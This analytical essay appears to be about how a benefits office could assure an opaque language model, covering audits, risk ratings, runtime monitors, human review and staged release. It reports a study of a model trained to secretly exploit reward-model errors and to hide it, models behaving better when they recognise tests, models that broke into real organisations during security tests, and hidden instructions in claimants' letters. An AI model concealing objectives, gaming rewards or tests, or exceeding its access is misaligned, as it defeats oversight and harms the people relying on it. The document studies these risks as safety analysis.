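In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested whether auditors could find a problem deliberately put in a language model. Developers often train language models with a separate reward model, which scores answers in place of human raters. The researchers first trained a language model on invented documents about errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit many of these errors and to conceal that it was doing so. The language model also exploited errors it had only read about, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models.

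Four teams then investigated the model without being told what the objective was. The three teams with access to the weights and training data all found it. Between them, they used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and attempts to elicit revealing behaviour from the model. The fourth team could only query the model and did not find the objective.

The result is consistent with the argument for deeper access, but the experiment was small. If access made no difference and exactly one of the four teams failed, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the team with the least access. A supplier could also reasonably ask whether an auditor needs the weights or the training data, and the experiment cannot settle this because the successful teams had both.

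The planted objective was probably easier to find than an accidental one would be. The training data contained documents about the errors that the model exploited, so an auditor could find them by searching for "reward model". If a model had learned a bad behavior only because it happened to earn high scores, its training data would contain no such documents. The teams also had good reason to suspect a hidden objective. All four examined the same model, so the experiment does not show how often auditors would report a hidden objective in a model without one.

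Gurnee and colleagues face the same difficulty. With their lens, they found "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to exploit reward models, and "secretly" and "trick" in one trained to write malicious code. Someone who knows what a model was trained to do can more easily pick out the significant words on a long list.

Planted problems are still worth using, because there is little reason to believe an auditor's report that a model is clean if she misses them. If she finds them, how far to trust her depends on how closely they resemble real problems. Suppose 10 percent of models have a hidden objective, and auditors find 90 percent of planted objectives and never raise a false alarm. If they also find 90 percent of real ones, a clean report lowers the probability of a hidden objective from 10 percent to about 1.1 percent. If they find only 30 percent of real ones, the probability after a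 clean report is still about 7.2 percent. Nobody knows whether the detection rate for real objectives is closer to 90 percent or 30 percent.

### The risk rating of Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. The model's *System Card* (2026), a report on its pre-release tests, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". Misalignment here means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. As grounds for this rating, the card cites the company's August risk report rather than any particular finding from inside the model.

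Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases the rating on eight claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act undetected, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit some kinds of harm. None of the eight is specifically about interpretability. The report bases the claim about unnoticed misalignment on experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, the nature of the actual training, and an assessment of the models' alignment.

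Evidence from inside a model would most naturally contribute to that last support. Anthropic has used such evidence in earlier assessments. For Claude Opus 4.6, researchers tried using interpretability methods to investigate the model's behaviour. For Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, they used sparse autoencoders, directions in the activations linked to emotions, and a method that translates activations into sentences. Researchers can use these methods to explain a troubling answer or decide what to test next, but in the risk report the resulting evidence could at most strengthen or weaken one support for one claim.

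Anthropic considers unnoticed misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" given any one of the four supports, and "very unlikely" given all four. Whether the four together justify the stronger conclusion depends on how independent they are. If models often recognise tests and behave better in them, the experience with earlier models and the alignment assessment will both be too favourable. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its report.

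The rating's history suggests that incidents have affected it more than interpretability has. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 cited a "very low" alignment risk for the earlier Claude Fable 5. Anadolu Agency reported that, in the same month, the company disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured security tests. On 1 September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the rating to "low" and attributed the change to increased uncertainty after incident disclosures. This is one of the clearest examples of uncertainty raising a risk rating, because Anthropic did not claim that the new model was worse.

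According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), the new model did better than any other the company had put through its automated behavioural audit, which covers thousands of simulated scenarios. This result did not reverse the change in the rating, which stayed at "low".

The rating also stayed the same for a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi reports that Anthropic thought its alignment assessment provided weaker support for the rating this time, because the model was more capable, but that the other evidence was enough. He tentatively agrees with the rating, but complains that such judgements are ultimately a matter of "vibes". If the rating can stay the same when the alignment assessment provides weaker support, the interpretability evidence in that assessment is probably not the main basis for the rating.

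An assessor at the benefits office should therefore not lower her own rating of Opus 5.5 just because its developer studies its internals. The rating also concerns catastrophic harm, and a model could be safe in that sense and still wrongly refuse one eligible claim in 50. She could give credit for a specific result, such as specialists finding the cause of an error, removing it and showing that the error rate fell.

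### Embedded outside evaluators

Anthropic let outside groups test Opus 5.5 before release, including METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR (2026) had API access for ten business days and used five tasks to judge how much the model might speed up AI research. METR wrote the summary under an unpaid agreement and approved the final text after Anthropic had the chance to review and edit it. An assessor can use this as independent evidence about the model's research ability, but it does not inform the misalignment rating because METR did not try to assess the model's alignment.

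Ten days before the release, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that AI companies should embed third-party evaluators. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Evaluators working inside a company could in principle see confidential documents, follow a model through training and examine its internals without taking a copy away, which would address much of the security objection.

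These are voluntary commitments, and their value for assurance depends on the terms. Casper and colleagues argue that nobody can interpret an audit properly without knowing what access the auditors had and which methods they used. Evaluators who could see the internal test results but not publish them would help the developer more than its customers. A benefits office would need a public report that stated the model version, the evaluators' access and the questions they examined. The developer could correct the report for security reasons but could not soften its findings. Fifty offices could then benefit from one inspection that none of them could afford alone.

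## Limits on the opaque component's role

A benefits office that cannot get its language model inspected can still decide how much depends on it. Safety engineers routinely do this with parts they don't fully trust. They keep the part away from functions where a failure would do the most harm, restrict its inputs and outputs, add a separate device that takes over when something goes wrong, or have a person check the result. The model stays opaque, but an assessor has less to establish about it. The Canadian questionnaire gives the same 15 percent deduction for almost any mix of safeguards, although their effects vary greatly and an assessor can often work them out.

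### Keeping the model out of critical functions

A current example of exclusion is PIC/S's *Annex 22*, a draft annex on AI to the EU guidelines on good manufacturing practice (GMP) for medicines. PIC/S, an international scheme through which medicines inspectorates cooperate, consulted on the draft with the European Commission in 2025. The draft covers AI models in critical applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. A camera system that rejects cracked vials would probably count.

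Under the draft, a model in a critical application must be static, meaning it doesn't keep learning in use, and deterministic, meaning it always gives the same output for the same input. Generative AI and large language models "should not be used in critical GMP applications". A factory may use them for non-critical work if qualified, trained staff are always responsible for ensuring the outputs suit their purpose. A language model could therefore edit a training leaflet for someone to check, but it could not decide whether to release a batch of tablets.

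The published text still contains this bar, but the final version may not. The annex was still a consultation draft on 4 November 2026, according to the consultant Sachin Bhandari's Pharmaceutical Online column, *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*. The European Medicines Agency received about 1,300 comments on it. In May, Brendan Cuddy, who chairs the agency's inspectors' working group, told O'Connell (2026), in *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP*, that the drafting group would consider a different test. It would be based on a model's impact on patients and products, and on how the manufacturer can reduce the risk, instead of on whether the model is deterministic.

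EMA held a workshop on this in the summer. The workshop page, *Good manufacturing practice*, includes the question of whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and oversight would be enough. EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a June meeting, give early 2027 as the expected publication date.

The draft's test is a poor guide to opacity. The draft allows a deep neural network that inspects vials and gives the same answer every time, though the network may be just as unreadable as a language model. The manufacturer has to record which features contributed to each decision in testing, but the tools for this, such as SHAP or heat maps, have the weaknesses already described. Running an open-weight language model on fixed settings might make its answers exactly repeatable, but it would not make the model easier to understand.

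A test based on impact and mitigation would be better targeted than a ban, but a ban is much easier to enforce. An inspector can find out in a morning whether a factory uses a language model to release batches. She can't judge whether the guardrails around that model are good enough without knowing what evidence would show it, and EMA was still asking experts about that in June.

The benefits office could write its own exclusion, under which the language model may pay a claim or pass it to a caseworker but may never refuse one. Suppose the office receives 25,000 claims a year, and the model on its own would refuse all 5,000 ineligible claims and 100 of the 20,000 eligible ones. Caseworkers would decide those 5,100 claims instead. At 20 minutes each, that would take 1,700 hours a year, or about one full-time job.

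The model can no longer wrongly refuse anybody, but it can still pay people who aren't eligible. A hidden instruction in a claimant's letter is as much of a threat as before, since its purpose would be to get the claim paid. The change still makes the model's errors less harmful, because a wrong payment costs the office money, while a wrong refusal may leave a family unable to pay its rent.

### Narrowing inputs and outputs

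The Annex 22 draft also requires a manufacturer to describe all the data a model will receive, including rare variations, and to check regularly that the real inputs still match the description. Bhandari gives an example of a mismatch. A client had built an AI tool to classify deviations (departures from approved procedure) by severity. At a packaging site, the tool never rated a deviation higher than medium, because it had been trained on data from a factory that made sterile products. It gave a low score when it didn't find words from its training data, such as "sterile", and some of those deviations should have been rated high risk.

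A few lines of ordinary software could have prevented this by rejecting reports from any site missing from the training data. Nobody has to understand the model to write such a rule. As Pinacho-Davidson points out, people can inspect the software around a model even when they can't inspect the model. The client chose a procedure instead, and staff now need a formal change and an assessment before they use the tool at a new site.

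Input limits work best when a simple program can check them, such as limits on the site, the type of claim or the version of the form. A limit like "letters that the model will understand" is useless because only the model could apply it. Even if the office restricted its language model to one kind of benefit, it would still have no control over what claimants write.

Developers can limit the language model's job. If the model only copies facts from a letter onto a form for a decision tree, a program can catch impossible values, such as a monthly income of £90,000 on a claim for low-income support. It would not catch £900 misread as £1,900.

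Another way to narrow the outputs is to let the model abstain. Under the Annex 22 draft, a manufacturer should consider having the model mark a case "undecided" when its confidence score is very low. How much this helps depends on whether the scores are lower when the model is wrong. Suppose the benefits office sends caseworkers the lowest-scoring tenth of its 20,000 eligible claims, which take 667 hours to review. If 60 of the 100 wrongful refusals are in that tenth, 40 remain among the other 18,000 claims, or one in 450. If the scores are unrelated to the errors, only about ten are in that tenth, and the rate among the other claims stays at one in 200. The office can use trial results to check beforehand whether low scores go with errors, without access to the model's internals.

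### Run-time assurance in aircraft

A runtime monitor checks a component during operation and switches to a safer alternative when the component misbehaves. Aviation has a standard for this, ASTM International's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), usually called F3269-21, which ASTM's catalogue lists as active. It is mainly for unmanned aircraft and covers any "complex function" that engineers did not develop to accepted aviation standards. This includes both machine learning, which is inherently opaque, and bought-in parts whose source code is withheld.

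Four components surround the complex function. An input manager checks incoming data and marks invalid values, such as a compass reading of 400 degrees. A safety monitor watches the function's output, the aircraft's behaviour or both. When either crosses a set threshold, the monitor selects a recovery function, such as a simple autopilot that climbs, and a switch hands control to it. The monitor may hand control back once the complex function behaves acceptably again. How rigorously engineers have to develop all four components depends on how dangerous a failure of the complex function would be.

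The standard's example is a ground collision avoidance system of the kind fitted to US Air Force F-16s. The pilot is the function that nobody can assure, because even a licensed pilot may become disoriented or lose consciousness. When impact is imminent, whatever the reason, the system gives control to an autopilot, which pulls the aircraft away from the ground and then returns control to the pilot.

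The threshold depends on how long detection and recovery take. Suppose a drone must never go below 30 metres and can descend at 10 metres a second. If the monitor needs half a second to detect a problem and the recovery function needs another second to stop the descent, the drone can drop up to 15 metres before it stops. The threshold must therefore be at least 45 metres.

The protection also has limits, which the designer has to calculate:

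covered conditions = (R1 ∪ R2 ∪ …) ∩ (M1 ∪ M2 ∪ …)

Engineers can show in advance that each monitor detects misbehaviour, and that each recovery function keeps the aircraft safe, only under certain conditions. The aircraft is protected only where at least one monitor and at least one recovery function both work. If a drone's only monitor fails in heavy rain and its only recovery function fails in strong wind, the drone is protected only when there is neither heavy rain nor strong wind. The standard requires designers to keep the system within the conditions where it is protected.

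Slides from Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) argue that a learned component may still behave unexpectedly, but this design keeps that behavior from affecting safety. That holds within the covered conditions, as long as the monitor and the recovery function work. ASTM warns designers not to use run-time assurance to make up for a badly designed complex function, and simple arithmetic supports the warning. If the function misbehaves once in 100 flight hours and recovery fails once in 1,000 attempts, the aircraft is in danger about once in 100,000 hours. If the function misbehaves every hour, the aircraft is in danger about once in 1,000 hours.

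The ground collision system works because it can measure the danger without any information about the pilot's reasons. The benefits office has no comparable way to measure whether a refusal is wrong. Checking a refusal means deciding whether the claimant is eligible, which is the task the model was given. A monitor in the office can usually look only for signs of error, and some errors will not show any.

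### What a monitor cannot see

Suppose the language model also drafts letters to claimants, and one letter in 100 contains a mistake that could cost someone money. The office adds a monitor, a program that compares every date and amount in the letter with the office's records. The fallback is safe because a caseworker writes any letter that the monitor stops. In trials the monitor catches 99 percent of bad letters. At that rate, one letter in 10,000 goes out with such a mistake.

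Suppose that 10 percent of the bad letters contain a mistake of another kind, such as a promise of help that the rules don't allow. These letters have no wrong dates or amounts, so the monitor passes all of them. It still misses 1 percent of the other 90 percent, so in total it misses 0.9 + 10 = 10.9 percent of bad letters. About one letter in 920 is then bad and still gets sent.

| Monitor | Bad letters it misses | Bad letters sent |
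|---|---|---|
| Catches 99 percent of every kind | 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Catches 99 percent of what it can see, blind to 10 percent | 10.9% | About 1 in 920 |
| Catches everything it can see, blind to 10 percent | 10% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Catches 99 percent of what it can see, blind to 30 percent | 30.7% | About 1 in 330 |

Even a perfect date checker would only improve the result from one in 920 to one in 1,000, because nearly all the remaining errors are in the blind spot. The trial figure of 99 percent may still be honest. If the engineers tested the monitor on bad letters they had written themselves, and none of them thought to include promises, it did catch 99 percent of those letters.

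The remedy is a second monitor that works differently, since two copies of the date checker would do no better than one. ASTM notes that monitors may use different methods and inputs. If a second program looked for any sentence about future payments and caught half of the letters that the date checker missed, about one bad letter in 1,830 would go out.

Every monitor also stops some good letters, which a caseworker then has to handle. ASTM tells designers to set an acceptable false alarm rate, and in an office that rate depends on how many stopped letters staff have time to handle. If the monitor suddenly stopped half of the letters, claimants would wait weeks for decisions, which would also harm those with no income.

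### A large model as the monitor

Another large language model is the obvious candidate for catching unwarranted promises, because it can read the whole letter. Wood and Rebera accept that a machine may sometimes be the right overseer, since it doesn't get tired or distracted. A second language model might well catch many bad letters, but it is hard to show that it fails independently of the first model.

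A language model that checks another language model probably won't fail independently of it. The two models probably learned from much of the same text, so if that text contains an outdated benefit rule, both may apply it. A claimant's hidden instruction that works on one may also work on the other. If both come from the same supplier, one update may change both. An analyst can read a date checker's code to see which errors it will miss, but she can't do that with a language model, so she would have to test for shared failures.

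The figure of one in 10,000 came from multiplying two rates, which is valid only if the monitor catches 99 percent of the bad letters this particular model writes. Showing this with 95 percent confidence would require the monitor to catch 299 of them in a row. If one letter in 100 is bad, someone would need to read about 29,900 letters to find 299 bad ones, which would take nearly 2,500 hours at five minutes a letter.

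The office could instead treat the two models as one system and test the letters it produces. To show that fewer than one in 10,000 is bad, it would need to test practically the same number of letters, 29,956, and find no bad ones. A monitor that nobody can inspect may therefore improve the letters without reducing the amount of testing the assessor has to do.

Writing 299 bad letters herself would be much less work, but they would contain only the mistakes she had thought of. The ASTM standard requires the monitor itself to be an assured component, and a large language model would more naturally count as another complex function that needs a monitor.

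### Human review

Regulators often rely on human review here, and the Annex 22 draft lets a manufacturer put less effort into testing a model if a person makes the final decision. In return, the manufacturer must document that person's responsibilities, monitor their training and consistency as it would for any manual task, and keep records. For critical processes and lightly tested models, the person may have to review every output. Bhandari thinks meeting these requirements is harder than testing the model, because most teams have far more practice at testing software than at showing that a person reviews consistently.

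People tend to accept a machine's answers with too little scrutiny, a tendency called automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, measured this bias in doctors trained in AI. According to a summary in NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course assessed six fictitious patients and could consult GPT-4o. One group got error-free suggestions, while the other got suggestions into which the researchers had inserted serious mistakes. About 70 percent of participants consulted the model.

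According to AI-Rx, a healthcare newsletter, the doctors who received flawed advice scored 73.3 percent for diagnostic accuracy, compared with 84.9 percent for the others. The difference is 11.6 points, but the newsletter reports it as 14, which may include a statistical adjustment. It also reports that only three of the six cases contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the gap on the flawed cases was about 23 points.

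The trial was small and used invented patients. It measured the quality of the doctors' diagnoses, not the share of the model's errors they caught, which an assessor would most like to know. But the doctors were trained and free to ignore the model, and its bad advice still made their diagnoses noticeably worse. An assessor should not assume that a reviewer will catch nearly every error just because she is qualified and makes the final decision.

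The office can measure its detection rate by planting known errors among real files. If a caseworker caught 29 planted errors in a row, the office could say with 95 percent confidence that she catches at least nine in ten errors of that kind. If caseworkers instead caught 60 percent, 40 of the 100 wrongful refusals a year would remain, and the rate would fall from one in 200 to one in 500. That reduction is worthwhile, but much smaller than people tend to expect when they hear that a human checks every decision.

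Wood and Rebera explain why a person who is formally in charge may be unable to intervene. She may not understand the system well enough or be able to follow every step. The process may be too fast, as in high-frequency trading, or automation bias may affect her judgement. They also describe a case where review works. A security system flags someone as a threat, and a guard checks the video and sees that the person is unarmed. The guard can recognise the mistake without knowing why the system made it.

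The guard has time to look, a source of information other than the system's verdict, and the authority not to act on that verdict. A caseworker needs all three. If the office allows her two minutes for each refusal instead of 20, reviews take 170 hours a year instead of 1,700, but she can't read a benefit file in two minutes and will mostly confirm the system's verdict. If she has to justify every refusal she overturns but none that she confirms, she will probably overturn fewer.

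Independent information is the condition offices most easily overlook. If the caseworker sees only the model's summary of a letter, she can't notice what the summary left out. She needs the letter itself, and ideally she decides before she sees the model's answer. Explanations on the screen may help her or make her more likely to agree with the model. Even then, she and the model will make some of the same errors, since handwriting that the model misread may be hard for her to read too.

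Even a careful reviewer cannot detect some errors by checking files one at a time. At Bhandari's client, the quality team approved each classification, and each one looked plausible. The fault appeared only when someone compared several months of results and saw that one site never had a high-risk deviation.

### Staged release and operational monitoring

The office can expand the model's role in stages. If it eventually wants the model to refuse claims without a caseworker, it could first record the model's answers while caseworkers decide every claim, then let the model refuse claims on its own in one branch, and then in all of them. Each stage produces evidence from real claims and limits the harm if earlier trials were misleading.

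If the true rate of wrongful refusals were one in 50, rather than the one in 200 found in the trial, a full release would cause 400 eligible people a year to lose their benefit. In a first stage covering 500 eligible claims, the office should expect about ten wrongful refusals at the higher rate and two or three at the trial rate. It could decide in advance to stop the release if it found seven. This rule would stop a model with the higher rate about 87 percent of the time and one with the trial rate about 1 percent of the time. Nobody would lose money during this stage because caseworkers would still be making the decisions.

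The stages need to last long enough to include unusual claims, but they will never include every kind. After release, the office therefore has to keep monitoring the model's performance and its inputs, which the Annex 22 draft lists separately. The inputs are easier to monitor. If the share of claims with redundancy pay jumps from 1 percent to 8 percent, a simple count will show it within days, and the office can send those claims to caseworkers until it has tested the model on them.

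Changes in performance take much longer to detect, because somebody has to decide files again to find the errors. Suppose caseworkers recheck 100 of the model's refusals every month, which takes 400 hours a year, and about two in each sample are wrong. If the model starts wrongly refusing twice as many people, the sample will contain about four errors, which in any one month could easily be chance. An office that raised the alarm at 19 errors in six months would detect the change about four times in five and would raise a false alarm about three times in 100. By then, roughly 50 more eligible people would have lost their benefit. This monitoring finds large failures quickly but moderate ones slowly, so it is a weak substitute for knowing the error rate before release.

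### When the model changes

All of this evidence, like a test result, applies to one version of the model. Under the Annex 22 draft, a manufacturer must assess whether any change to the model, the surrounding system or the process calls for a new test of the model, and must fully justify a decision not to run one. That decision is hard to justify for a language model, whose supplier may not announce the change. A year of good results with the old version therefore supports hardly any claim about the new one.

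An update to the model can also weaken a monitor that hasn't changed. Suppose the new model writes just as many bad letters, but 30 percent of them now contain unwarranted promises instead of 10 percent. The date checker works as before, but bad letters go out nearly three times as often, at one in 330. EMA asked, in its questions for a workshop, how guardrails can remain effective when the underlying model evolves.

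ASTM is more optimistic and says one benefit of run-time assurance is that designers can upgrade the complex function after certification with few changes to the approval. This is reasonable for an aircraft, because a monitor that measures height doesn't depend on the kinds of mistake the function makes. A new autopilot that flies too low will cross the same threshold as the old one. Few monitors for office work are this independent of the function's mistakes.

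The safest response to an update is to go back to the first stage. With 500 eligible claims and about 125 ineligible ones, caseworkers need about 208 hours to decide every file again. If the supplier updates the model four times a year, this takes 833 hours, and the monthly rechecks add 400. The office would spend 1,233 hours a year checking a model that refuses claims by itself, to save the 1,700 hours caseworkers would take to decide those claims. Since the net saving is 467 hours, the office might reasonably leave refusals to the caseworkers.
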